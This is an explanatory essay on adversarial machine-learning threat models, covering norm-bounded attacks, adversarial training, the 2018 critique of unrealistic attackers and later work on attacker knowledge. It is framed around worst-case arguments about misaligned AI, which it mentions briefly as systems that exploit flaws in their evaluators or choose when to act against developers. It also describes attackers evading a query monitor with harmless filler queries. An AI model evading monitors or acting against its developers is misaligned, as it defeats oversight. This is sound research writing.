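# Whether critiques of unrealistic adversarial attack models undercut worst-case arguments about misaligned AI

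## Adversarial examples, threat models and perturbation budgets

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people can deliberately make machine learning systems fail, and how engineers can stop them. The standard example is a photograph with changes too faint for a person to notice that cause an image-recognition program to mislabel it. Such attacks are older than the current kind of AI. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces the early cases to work from 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups independently worked out how to use optimization to generate such inputs for neural networks, and a very large literature followed.

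Most defenses in that literature guard against the same hypothetical attacker, who is given an ordinary image and may alter it only very slightly. Real attackers seldom face this limit, as *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams et al., 2018) points out.

Worst-case reasoning also appears throughout the literature on misaligned AI, meaning AI systems that pursue something other than what their developers intended. Many people who worry about such systems think that good average behavior offers little reassurance once a system is capable enough. They argue that strong optimization may find the flaws in whatever scores it, that a system that passes its tests may still fail on an input nobody tried, or that the system may itself choose when to act against its developers. People sometimes cite adversarial examples as evidence in these arguments. If the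 standard attacker in adversarial machine learning was artificial, is worst-case reasoning about misaligned AI flawed in the same way?

The answer depends on what the standard attacker could do. Two formulas and some simple arithmetic describe most of this.

### What the attacker wants, knows and may do

A classifier is a program that assigns an input one label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "frog" for a photograph. Today it is usually a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers fit the parameters to labeled examples by reducing the loss, a number that measures how far the network's output is from the right answer.

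In the broad sense, which Gilmer and colleagues adopt, an adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately built to make a model err. Many papers use a narrower sense, and NIST also describes adversarial examples as inputs that resemble an original sample but change the model's prediction. The narrow sense allows only small changes by definition, so a spam email written from scratch to beat a filter is not an adversarial example. The broad sense sets no such limit, so a threat model has to specify what the attacker may do.

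A threat model states an attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted actions. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defense, because without one it is unclear what would count as breaking the defense. An attacker with no restrictions could flip bits in the network's parameters, which would defeat any classifier. The attacker's goal may be to cause any error (an untargeted attack) or a particular one, such as getting a malicious program labeled as harmless (a targeted attack). The action space is the set of inputs or moves available to the attacker.

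A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its parameters, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about its internals but can often submit inputs and see the outputs. Some attackers fall in between, for instance those who know the network's design but not its parameters. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), white-box evaluation has become the most common kind because it permits the strongest attacks and so measures a defense's robustness most accurately.

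The standard attacker, then, is an odd mixture, with complete knowledge of the target and almost no freedom of action.

### The perturbation budget

An image is a list of numbers, one for each color value of each pixel, and a perturbation δ is a list of the same length that the attacker adds to it. A norm reduces δ to a single number that measures how large the change is. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, regardless of how many others change. The perturbation budget ε is the largest size that the threat model allows, and an attack that must stay within it is called a norm-bounded attack.

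The attacker's problem is then

$$\delta_{adv} = \underset{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon}{\arg\max}\; L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

where x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters and L the loss. The subscript p says which norm is in use. In words: among all changes no larger than ε, find the one that makes the network most wrong.

Attackers usually search for adversarial perturbations with the same kind of gradient calculation used in training. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a 2024 essay on what adversarial examples mean for AI alignment, explains that training calculates how the loss would change with each parameter and adjusts the parameters slightly to lower it, while an attacker does the same with each pixel to raise it. The standard method, projected gradient descent, repeats this adjustment many times. Whenever the total change exceeds the budget ε, the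 method moves the image back to the nearest permitted point and continues.

A search that deliberately moves toward failure may find rare failures that tests on random inputs would miss. Carlini and colleagues give the arithmetic for a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching even one failure, so the system looks the same as one that never fails. This is a reason to study worst cases even if nobody wants to attack the system.

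### Training against the worst case

The main defense uses the attack as a training exercise. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the idea down as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The inner maximum is again the attacker's problem of finding the worst permitted change to a given image. The symbol 𝔼 denotes the average of those worst losses over images drawn from the data distribution 𝒟. The outer minimum picks the parameters that make this average as low as possible. In practice, developers do this through adversarial training, in which they attack each batch of training images and train the network on the altered images with their original labels.

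The loss in the inner problem has many separate peaks, so an attack may get stuck on a low one. Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the peaks it reached had very similar heights. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. Their best network for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of thumbnail photographs in ten categories, classified 46% of images correctly under their strongest attacks.

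They also claimed that if training drives the worst-case loss low enough, no *allowed* attack will fool the network, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. That is an advantage over patching a model against one known attack after another. But the claim covers only the perturbations that the researchers chose to allow, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who starts from a different image or changes the original by 2ε.

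### How much room the budget gives

Researchers train and test many classifiers on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, commonly using color images of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 1, so an image consists of 150,528 numbers. A popular ℓ∞ budget is 8/255. Images usually store each color value in whole steps from 0 to 255, so this budget lets the attacker change every value by up to eight steps, or about 3% of the full range.

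The most that this allows in ordinary ℓ2 distance is what the attacker gets by moving every number by the full amount:

$$\sqrt{150{,}528}\times\frac{8}{255}\;\approx\;388\times 0.0314\;\approx\;12.2$$

For comparison, *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) puts the typical distance between two ImageNet images at about 130. The largest possible distance, between an all-black image and an all-white one, is about 388. Even a perturbation that uses the entire budget is therefore less than a tenth of the typical distance between two images.

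A budget of 8/255 is also fairly large for images of this size. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the benchmark that ranks defended classifiers, uses it for CIFAR thumbnails but uses only 4/255 for ImageNet, which halves the maximum distance to about 6.1.

The distance comparison already shows that the budget covers a small neighborhood of each image, and it is fairer than a comparison by volume. The budget confines each of the 150,528 numbers to an interval at most 16/255 wide, so the permitted region takes up no more than about one part in 10^181,000 of the volume of the space of possible images. That figure exaggerates how restrictive the budget is, because nearly all of that space is colored static that no camera would produce.

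The neighborhood is small because both formulas keep the label y fixed while the image changes, which only makes sense if the right answer stays the same. Croce and colleagues accordingly rely on budgets that should leave the true label unchanged. Raising ε to make the attacker more realistic can change what people see in the image, as experiments by Gaziv and colleagues show. They used adversarially trained networks to design perturbations of ℓ2 size 30, then showed people the altered images for a fifth of a second and asked which of nine kinds of animal they saw. About 90% of the answers no longer matched the original category. Random changes of the same size had no such effect, nor did changes designed with an ordinary network. When a photograph of a dog has come to look like a frog to most people, a classifier that calls it a frog has arguably not made a mistake. Somebody would have to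 supply a new right answer for every altered image, and the norm-bounded setup exists largely to avoid that.

### An average is not a guarantee

The usual score is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under every permitted perturbation. It is only partly a worst-case guarantee, because it considers the worst permitted perturbation of each image but then averages across images. Gilmer and colleagues call it "an expectation over the data distribution, not a worst case guarantee."

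Bunzel (2026) reviewed 98 defended CIFAR-10 models from the RobustBench rankings at the 8/255 budget in *VanillaBench*. The most robust model labels 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.28% under attack. That is a large improvement on the 46% from 2017, though the attacks differ, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. For roughly one test image in four, either the model was already wrong or the attack found a permitted change that made it wrong. That failure rate might be acceptable to an insurer, but not to someone who needs the system never to fail.

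Even the 75.28% may be too high. Computing the true worst case is intractable for networks of any useful size, so evaluators run the best attacks they have and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. A better attack might succeed on some of those images, so the score is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. The error has often been large. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 proposed defenses that later attacks showed to be weaker than first reported. Certified methods give a lower bound, usually a pessimistic one, by counting the images for which they can prove that no permitted change will cause a misclassification. Each proof covers only the neighborhood of the image in question.

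A guarantee over all inputs would have to put a ceiling on a different quantity:

$$\max_{x\in\mathcal{X}}\; L(\theta,\, x,\, y(x))$$

Here 𝒳 is everything that anyone could feed to the system, and y(x) is the right answer for each input. The expression takes a maximum over all of 𝒳, with no average, starting image or ε. This maximum could be enormous even for a model with 100% robust accuracy on its test set, because the test set and its small neighborhoods make up so little of 𝒳.

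*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) points out that no useful classifier can keep its answer stable within distance ε of every possible input, as opposed to only around test images. If an image that the classifier labels "dog" is gradually blended into one that it labels "frog", the label has to switch somewhere along the way, and an arbitrarily small change to an image at that point will change its label. This is true even of a classifier that never makes a mistake. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* lets the model decline to answer near a boundary between labels, while *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) requires stability only where the model's confidence is high enough, so neither guarantees a stable answer for every input. Proving stability at any number of selected points does not establish it everywhere either, as *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*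 (2023) explains.

Image classifiers come with test sets that people have already labeled with the right answers, but arguments about misaligned systems usually concern outputs and plans that an evaluator has to judge as they arise. The evaluator can be a test, a human judge, or a reward model, which is a network that developers train to predict how people would rate an output.

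## The 2018 charge that real attackers are not limited to small changes

In July 2018, Gilmer and four colleagues at Google Brain and Princeton asked who would attack a real system under the rules that most defense papers used. They found well over fifty recent papers that gave the attacker a randomly drawn input and allowed only small changes to it, and they could not match those rules to any real security problem. The first charge against standard attack models is therefore that they give attackers fewer options than real attackers have. Whether the models also assume too much knowledge or effort on the attacker's part is a separate dispute.

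Ian Goodfellow, one of the five, coined the term "adversarial example" and helped to introduce the norm-bounded metric in 2014, so he had more reason than most to defend the standard rules. Yet a month before the joint paper, *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018), the write-up of his keynote lecture, described norm-bounded attacks as a toy game with little bearing on practical security. The joint paper sets out two points on which he still disagreed with his co-authors.

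### Which papers the charge covers

Gilmer and colleagues criticized only papers that both propose a defense against the worst small change to an input the model handles correctly and justify that defense on security grounds.

The 2018 paper exempts some older security research on spam filters, malware detectors and network intrusion from its criticism. One of these spam papers limits how many changes the attacker can make, but it is exempt because it gives a realistic reason for the limit. The criticism also excludes defenses against small perturbations that have another purpose, such as improving accuracy on new data or imitating biology more closely, and the much larger literature that treats learning as a minimax game, in which the designer picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

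That last exemption, for minimax, matters for arguments about misaligned AI because minimax is about as general as worst-case reasoning gets. Gilmer and colleagues objected to a particular set of worst cases chosen without looking at any real attacker. They neither defended nor attacked minimax itself.

### Five sets of rules for an attacker

To show what the defense papers had skipped, Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers into five action spaces, from the most confined to the least.

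| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes that no person can detect | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, with any changes that keep its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that seems genuine to a person | A television advertisement that slips a command to a voice assistant |
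| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a certain kind of content | Spam that still has to deliver its advertisement |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that checks its owner's face |

The boxing match shows that a real attacker may care little about subtlety. Viewers of an illegal stream want the pirate to succeed, so they will put up with a cropped picture, an odd border or a recording of somebody else's television. Pirates already use all three. They still have to show the match, but they can change nearly every pixel by a large amount.

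A spammer is even less constrained, because spam doesn't have to stay close to an original message. Some spammers put their text in an image that they compose from scratch to get past the filter. The phone thief doesn't have to please or deceive any human, and only has to hold something physical in front of the camera.

The paper acknowledges that the voice assistant is a weaker case. The example works only if the device doesn't confirm the command aloud and the attacker has to avoid making someone in the room suspicious. Without that listener, the attacker could play a strange noise instead.

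For the top row, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product, service or system whose attackers would need to make undetectable changes, but found none. They grant that many attackers would prefer subtle changes, since a subtle attack is easier to deny and may work for longer. But these attackers can make more noticeable changes when subtle ones fail, so a defense that stops only subtle attacks won't stop them.

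The license plate is probably the nearest thing to a counterexample. A driver who wants to beat traffic cameras has some reason to keep the plate looking normal, in case the police stop the car for something else. The 2018 paper still argues that the attack is a poor choice. People can review the camera's photographs, and a driver can contest a wrong ticket in court, so fooling the software may only draw closer scrutiny. A clear spray that overexposes the photograph would also keep human reviewers from reading the plate.

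A failed search doesn't prove that no such case exists, and the paper acknowledges that one may yet turn up. But the search was for just one plausible example, in a field with dozens of papers that claimed to improve security.

Even if attacks had to be subtle, norms would be a bad way to measure subtlety. Hardly anyone will notice if you shift a photograph sideways by one pixel, yet for most images the shift is a large change in every norm. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) altered a photograph of a rose hip in four ways, each with the same ℓ∞ size of 240/255, nearly the whole range. Added noise, motion blur and a change in color saturation each left the picture showing a rose hip, but the fourth change turned it into something else. Because all four changes are the same size, no limit ε on that size can allow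 the first three and exclude the fourth.

### Stop signs, malware and easier ways to attack

The defense papers did offer some motivating examples, which Gilmer and colleagues went through. In the most common one, an attacker makes tiny changes to a stop sign, and a self-driving car misreads it and crashes.

Their reply includes a photograph of a stop sign that has been knocked over. Knocking a sign over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle, whereas faint adversarial changes may fail when the camera sees the sign from a new position. An attacker could also put a bag over the sign. Signs blow down in storms too, and some intersections lack signs they should have, so designers of self-driving cars have to handle missing signs even without an attacker. A sign detector that resists faint changes but reads ordinary signs slightly worse may well be a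 bad trade.

This argument is a little hasty, because somebody will report a fallen sign, while a doctored one might stay up for months. But that only gives the attacker a reason to try the subtle method first, and the easier methods are still available.

Malware is a better example, because the attackers are real and numerous. At least two defense papers had trained networks to resist a small number of changes to the list of features that a malware detector reads. That would be the right defense only if malware authors started from a randomly chosen malicious program and altered as few of those features as possible. Actual malware authors can write any program that runs and does its damage, and most such programs are nowhere near the original by anyone's measure of distance. The more sophisticated authors already produce viruses that encrypt their own contents and scramble the code that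 decrypts them.

Much the same is true of face recognition. Researchers had built patterned glasses that could make a recognition system misidentify the wearer as someone else. If a guard stands next to the camera, an intruder would do better with a good prosthetic disguise that fools both the guard and the system.

### Attacking with ordinary inputs

The simplest attack in the paper, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, makes no changes to the input. The attacker submits ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. Every defense they surveyed made some errors on ordinary test data, so all were vulnerable to this attack unless the rules forbade it. Many of the defenses also raised the error rate on ordinary data, which made the defended model easier to attack this way than an undefended one.

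The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's 2026 review labels 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, so an attacker trying ordinary images would need only about 16 on average to find a mistake. Members of the public had already used a similar approach on Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog. Presumably few of them knew anything about machine learning, but they posted photographs on Twitter that had fooled the app, including ones of a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume.

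The implications of the test set attack are less clear, and Goodfellow and his co-authors disagreed about them. His co-authors concluded that worse accuracy on ordinary data should count as worse security, and that a model that makes errors on a larger share of its possible inputs should be easier to attack. In a subsection under his own name, Goodfellow replied that ordinary test error is the wrong measure once somebody is attacking, and that it matters more whether errors are easy to find, whether attackers can repeat them, and whether the same errors appear in many models.

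He gave an example in which the volume of errors does not indicate how easily an attacker can find them. The fast gradient sign method, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the model's loss, then moves every pixel by ε in that direction. This produces one altered image for each original. These images take up zero volume in the space of possible inputs, yet an undefended model gets most of them wrong, and anyone with the gradient can produce them.

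Goodfellow wanted designers to estimate how often attacks would occur in practice and then choose the model that does best on that mix of clean and attacked inputs. For one pair of ImageNet models, the defended one was the better choice only if attacks made up at least 7.1% of the inputs. A second defended model was not the best choice at any rate of attack.

Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, took the disagreement further. An attacker who has found one mistake can simply send it again. Let r be the model's ordinary error rate and m the number of inputs that the attacker may submit. The attacker needs 1/r tries on average to find a mistake and repeats it from then on, so the error rate under attack is roughly

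$$\tilde{r} \;=\; \frac{m - 1/r}{m}$$

If a CIFAR-10 classifier errs 2% of the time, an attacker with 10,000 submissions finds a mistake after about 50 tries and repeats it 9,950 times, which gives an error rate of 99.51%. To keep that rate down to 5%, the classifier's ordinary error rate would have to be about one in 10,000, and even lower for a longer deployment. That is probably impossible for many tasks because the inputs themselves are too ambiguous.

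So improving the model's accuracy, which his co-authors had recommended, only delays the attacker. Adversarial training doesn't help either, since it usually leaves the ordinary error rate unchanged or raises it. Goodfellow thought a secure model would have to keep changing after deployment. His deliberately crude example is a model that stores every input and gives no answer when one is repeated. An attacker who has a copy of the model can beat this defense by collecting thousands of different mistakes in advance.

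Goodfellow also points out limits to this arithmetic. It assumes that failed attempts have no consequences for the attacker, which is false at a guarded entrance, and that any mistake by the model is enough. An attacker who needs one specific wrong answer may wait far longer, and the test set attack hardly works against a speech recognizer, which can output an enormous number of sentences. Still, both sides of this disagreement assume an attacker with more freedom than the standard rules allow.

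### A toy problem whose solution did not generalize

According to Gilmer and colleagues, the standard rules grew out of research on neural networks rather than security. The researchers who first reported that faint changes could fool neural networks were surprised by what this implied about the networks, and were not thinking about attackers. In 2014, Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy proposed measuring the error rate within a small norm ball. They meant this as a toy problem that would be easy to score, since altered images keep their labels, and they hoped that whatever solved it would also solve harder problems.

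Since Goodfellow is an author of both papers, this is close to first-hand testimony about what the metric was for.

Neither hope worked out. Scoring turned out to be very hard, as shown by the 18 defenses that later attacks weakened. Some papers even reported that their models did better against a strictly stronger attacker. Those evaluations must have missed something, because a stronger attacker can always copy a weaker one. The best defenses trained models directly on the metric and didn't seem to help against other kinds of attack.

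The paper reports its own test of this on MNIST, a standard collection of small grayscale images of handwritten digits. The test used the leading defense, by Mądry and colleagues, which held up when each pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 (an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3). Other researchers had tried hard to break it within that limit and failed.

In their first attack, Gilmer and colleagues altered only the background around the digit, which they defined as every pixel more than two steps away from a bright stroke. Anyone can still read the digit, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. In their second attack, they drew a single line across the image at a random angle and tried new lines until one worked. This needs no information about the network, and the median number of tries was 6.

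They were rightly unsurprised, since nobody had claimed that the defense covered such changes. Even a better defense under the standard rules is unlikely to cover them. The altered backgrounds put the images so far from the originals that a norm ball wide enough to include them would also include pictures of other digits, which need different labels.

An attack designed to break the rules is a severe test, so one might still hope that a defense would carry over to other *small* changes. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, looked at exactly this. They began with an artificial problem that they could analyze completely. Each input has a label y, either +1 or −1, one strong clue x₀ and a large number d of weak clues:

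$$x_0=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p_0\\ -y & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal{N}(y\eta,\,1),\quad \eta=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The strong clue, x₀, usually equals the label. Each weak clue is mostly noise and leans toward the label by a tiny amount, η, but together the weak clues are informative. A classifier can rely on x₀ or on the sum of the weak clues.

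An ℓ∞ attacker who may change every number by up to 2η can make all the weak clues favor the wrong answer, but can barely move x₀. An ℓ1 attacker, whose changes may total at most 2, can flip x₀, but a total change of 2 spread over thousands of weak clues barely affects their sum. A classifier that relies on x₀ therefore resists the ℓ∞ attacker and fails against the ℓ1 attacker, and the reverse is true of a classifier that relies on the weak clues. Tramèr and Boneh proved that any classifier's error rate, averaged over the two attackers, is at least one half, which is what it would get by giving the same answer every time.

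Real images are more complicated than this, and Tramèr and Boneh caution that results on such simple data need not show that the problem is unavoidable in practice. Their experiments on CIFAR-10 are more directly relevant. A network trained against ℓ∞ changes of 4/255 kept an accuracy of 71.0% against those changes. When the attacker could choose, for each image, between such a change and a rotation of up to 30 degrees with a shift of up to three pixels, accuracy fell to 8.7%. Training on both kinds of attack raised it to 65.7%, but it dropped to 56.0% when the attacker could combine a weaker rotation with a weaker ℓ∞ change on the same image.

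So the defenses can cover more kinds of attack if developers know about those attacks and train on them, but this usually lowers accuracy by five to ten percentage points, and sometimes by much more. On MNIST, separate networks could resist ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks quite well, but a single network trained on all three reached only about 50% accuracy.

Later work has partly addressed this problem. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, found that defenses don't carry over well even between different sizes of the same change. One CIFAR-10 network, trained against changes of 1/255, scored 86.8% against them and 20.5% against changes of 8/255. Their network, which takes the maximum size of the change as an additional input, does about as well at each size as a network trained for that size alone, but it only handles differences in size.

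Some evidence points the other way. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) also states that adversarial training protects mainly against the attacks used in training. But it reports that purification, which tries to clean an image before it reaches the classifier, gives better results against attacks the defense was not built for. That claim needs independent tests, because many promising defenses have failed once somebody attacked them properly. Evaluation has also broadened. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) scores networks on 23 types of perturbation, although 12 are still norm-bounded attacks.

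Goodfellow still thought the toy problem was worth studying, and this was his other disagreement with his co-authors, though a small one. In a footnote to the joint paper, he defends research on small perturbations as basic science when it reveals something fundamental about neural networks, and he adds that it may later have implications for security. His lecture compares norm balls to *Drosophila*, the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is convenient. His co-authors also wanted researchers to keep studying small perturbations, but to present the results as contributions to machine learning and drop the claim that they make systems safer.

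### Too confined rather than too powerful

Correcting the standard attacker in the way that Gilmer and colleagues propose generally makes the classifier look worse. Suppose that two attackers know the same things and have the same skill, and that every input in the first one's action space A is also in the second one's action space B. Then

$$\max_{x\in A} L(\theta,\,x,\,y(x))\;\le\;\max_{x\in B} L(\theta,\,x,\,y(x))$$

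The worst case over the larger set is at least as bad, because the second attacker can do whatever the first one does. The condition holds for most of the scenarios in the table if ε is small. For example, a slightly altered video of a boxing match still shows the match, and the pirate has many other options.

Some remarks in the paper do suggest that worst-case models can overstate the threat from real attackers. The paper expresses doubt that an attacker would know everything about a social media site's filter, or could keep probing it, when the site might ban the account after one forbidden upload. It quotes an older warning that a model of an all-knowing attacker may be "overly pessimistic". It also notes that companies use imperfect malware detectors where attackers have little financial reason to evade them.

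These remarks are a minor part of the case, though, and the paper mostly uses them to argue for studying attackers with less knowledge and more freedom. Its example is the random-line attack on MNIST, which requires no expertise and beats a defense that experts with full access had failed to break under the standard rules. The paper adds that a system must resist this kind of attacker before it can resist an expert with the same options.

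They thought a useful threat model should still place meaningful restrictions on the attacker, so that neither side wins automatically. Those restrictions should come from a real system, such as the need for malware to run or for a pirated match to be watchable.

One of their recommendations does move away from worst cases. They suggest that researchers collect many kinds of change that preserve an image's content, keep some of them out of training, and measure how often the model fails on those. They consider this more reliable than a worst-case score, though still limited. They recommend it because researchers kept getting the worst-case scores wrong, and they never suggest that rare failures are unimportant or that attackers won't find them.

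If anything, they expected a determined search to find such failures. They described adversarial examples as an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once people optimize for it. They also cited an earlier experiment, led by Gilmer, on artificial high-dimensional data. Some of its networks made fewer than one error in 100 million on ordinary inputs, yet an attacker could still reliably find their mistakes.

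## The later charge that attack models assume too much knowledge and effort

The second charge is that the attackers in research papers know more, try harder or have stronger motives than real attackers. The attacker in a paper often has a complete copy of the model, can query it (submit an input and see the output) as often as necessary, and knows a good deal about machine learning. A rare error is a security problem only if somebody looks for it, and by the early 2020s many people who ran deployed systems doubted that real attackers looked very hard.

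Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) gave the charge its slogan in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. Several of them worked at companies including Meta and Norton, and they based their argument on three case studies and a count of published papers.

### Cheap tricks against real systems

In papers on evading spam filters, the attacker usually faces a single content classifier and can see its verdict on a post. At Facebook, three other layers come before that classifier. One checks for scripts and bots, which also stops most attempts to query the system thousands of times. Another checks for fake or stolen accounts, and a third for behavior unlike that of normal users. A spammer whose post disappears doesn't learn which layer caught it, and the same post may get a different response the next time.

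In the second case study, Apruzzese and colleagues looked for adversarial examples in the logs of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector marked 9,174 pages as uncertain and passed them to human analysts. The researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they had 100 that might be adversarial examples. The phishers had used crude tricks, such as changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) and cropping it (20), and some pages combined several tricks. Phishers have used methods like these for decades, and none of them requires computing a gradient.

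Apruzzese and colleagues admit that only the attackers could say for certain how they made the pages. The sample is also limited to pages that left the detector unsure. A page that fooled the detector completely, which is what a skilled attacker would try to produce, would never have reached the analysts.

The third case was a 2021 competition in which contestants altered ten phishing pages so that they looked the same in a browser but got past seven detectors. Four teams managed all seventy evasions, with 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. Researchers often measure the effort behind an attack by its number of queries, but this leaves out much of the effort, such as time and expertise. The winning team used the fewest queries, but it consisted of two specialists who finished on the last of the 42 days. One person had finished on day 12 with 608 queries, and the team with 9,982 had probably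 automated most of the work. The result is also bad news for defenders, since all four teams succeeded without seeing inside the detectors, although they did see a probability score for each page.

Apruzzese and colleagues read all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 89% considered only deep learning, 63% used images and 20% ran experiments on a real system. More than a quarter never mentioned costs. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, thinks people should look at cybercrime in economic terms, because it is a business. In an exchange that Apruzzese and colleagues reprint, he says the optimization costs an attacker less than building a tool that can turn out many different attacks without leaving a recognizable signature.

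Attack researchers had noticed the gap too. In the 2021 slides *Adversarial attacks that matter*, Carlini graded several attacks on whether they had new ideas, a real system and a realistic threat model. Only an attack on ad blocking met all three criteria. That target makes sense because anyone can install an ad blocker, including an advertiser who wants to test ads against it.

### How much access outsiders have

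Case studies can't show how common these conditions are. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work on AI in industry about what outsiders could do with their systems. Only 4.1% reported that outsiders could both obtain the model and submit inputs to it, which is the access a white-box attack needs. For attacks that don't require obtaining the model, the figure was 34.6%.

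Respondents tended to allow either very few queries or an unlimited number. About 36% allowed none, about 16% allowed fewer than 100, and about 16% set no limit. Only 4.8% set a limit between 100 and 1,000, the range that 8 of the 11 black-box attacks in the comparison needed. Grosse and colleagues treat this as a mismatch between research and practice, but it shouldn't reassure defenders much, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works wherever the limit is higher, and about 24% of respondents allowed more than 1,000 or had no limit.

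They concluded that research often assumes attackers have too much access, but also that each of the six kinds of attack they examined was possible against some of the systems. The answers cover only the access respondents knew about, so the real exposure may be greater. The survey also dates from mid-2023 and left out people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. Public chatbots are designed to take queries from anyone, so the survey is probably weak evidence of how exposed they are.

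### Whether generous rules held defenses back

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* that researchers have rejected defenses that would work well enough in practice because the assumed attacker is too strong. They say researchers proposing an attack can assume whatever access they need and only have to find inputs that work, while a proposed defense has to withstand every attack, including ones that reviewers merely suspect might exist. The defense usually has to do so by changing the model itself. Account limits and monitoring don't count, because the attacker is assumed to be able to ignore them.

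They counted 21 papers on evasion attacks and 4 on defenses at two major security conferences in 2023. This imbalance fits their explanation, but it might also exist because good defenses are hard to build, as the long list of broken ones suggests.

The main example is a 2023 attack on software that flags suspicious access to hospital records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who somehow has the detection model and knows much of the access log. A week's log holds about 82,500 requests, so knowing 30% of it means knowing almost 25,000. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would know about 140. Someone in the IT department might have the necessary access, but that person could bypass the detector.

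Eykholt and colleagues also tested a defense that does not change the model. Attacks usually send many nearly identical queries in a row, so the defense stored the last 50 queries and raised an alarm when a new one was too similar. Against an adversarially trained image classifier, a white-box attack took about 21 queries on average and a black-box attack about 72. The defense detected the white-box attack in 93 of 100 trials and the black-box attack in 87, and it raised no false alarms on three collections of ordinary images and voice commands.

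The white-box result is less impressive than it looks, because an attacker who really has a copy of the model can prepare the attack offline, where no monitor will see it. Eykholt and colleagues also found that an attacker can evade the monitor by sending harmless images between the suspicious ones. With 35 rounds of harmless images, the monitor still caught 75 of 100 white-box attacks, but they report that longer gaps let the attacker succeed almost every time. They reply that the extra queries take time and money, and that an attacker who underestimates the necessary gap will be caught. That seems a fair defense of monitoring, but it means the monitor mostly delays attacks.

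### When a deployer should worry

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, turn the second charge into advice for companies. Robust models cost more to train and usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs, so a company should buy robustness only if it expects enough attacks. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and k the cost of an error under attack divided by the cost of an ordinary error. Assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model does no worse under attack than on ordinary inputs. Leaving out training costs, the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting is

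$$z^{*}=\frac{p\,k\,A}{(1-p)+p\,k}$$

When both kinds of error are equally harmful, k is 1 and this reduces to pA. In their example, the model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, so robustness justifies losing at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. Adversarial training lowered the accuracy of the networks that Eykholt and colleagues trained by about 10.5 points, far more than this standard allows.

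But the answer depends heavily on k. If an error under attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary one, the same formula allows a loss of nearly 48 points. Raff and colleagues recognize that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, for instance when a lender can recover a bad loan from an ordinary customer but not from a fraudster who has moved the money abroad. Their conclusion that most companies can do without robust models rests mainly on low estimates of p, which they say come from their own judgment.

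They still think governments, banks and companies whose models go into other companies' products should take the threat seriously. They reviewed eight published cases and found robust models most useful when a data breach has already exposed the model, or when the product gives attackers access to the model, as antivirus software does. Cylance, for example, used a list of trusted files to avoid false alarms, and anyone with the product could work out what was on the list. An attacker could then make malware look harmless by pasting in text associated with the trusted files.

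### What an attacker's ignorance is worth

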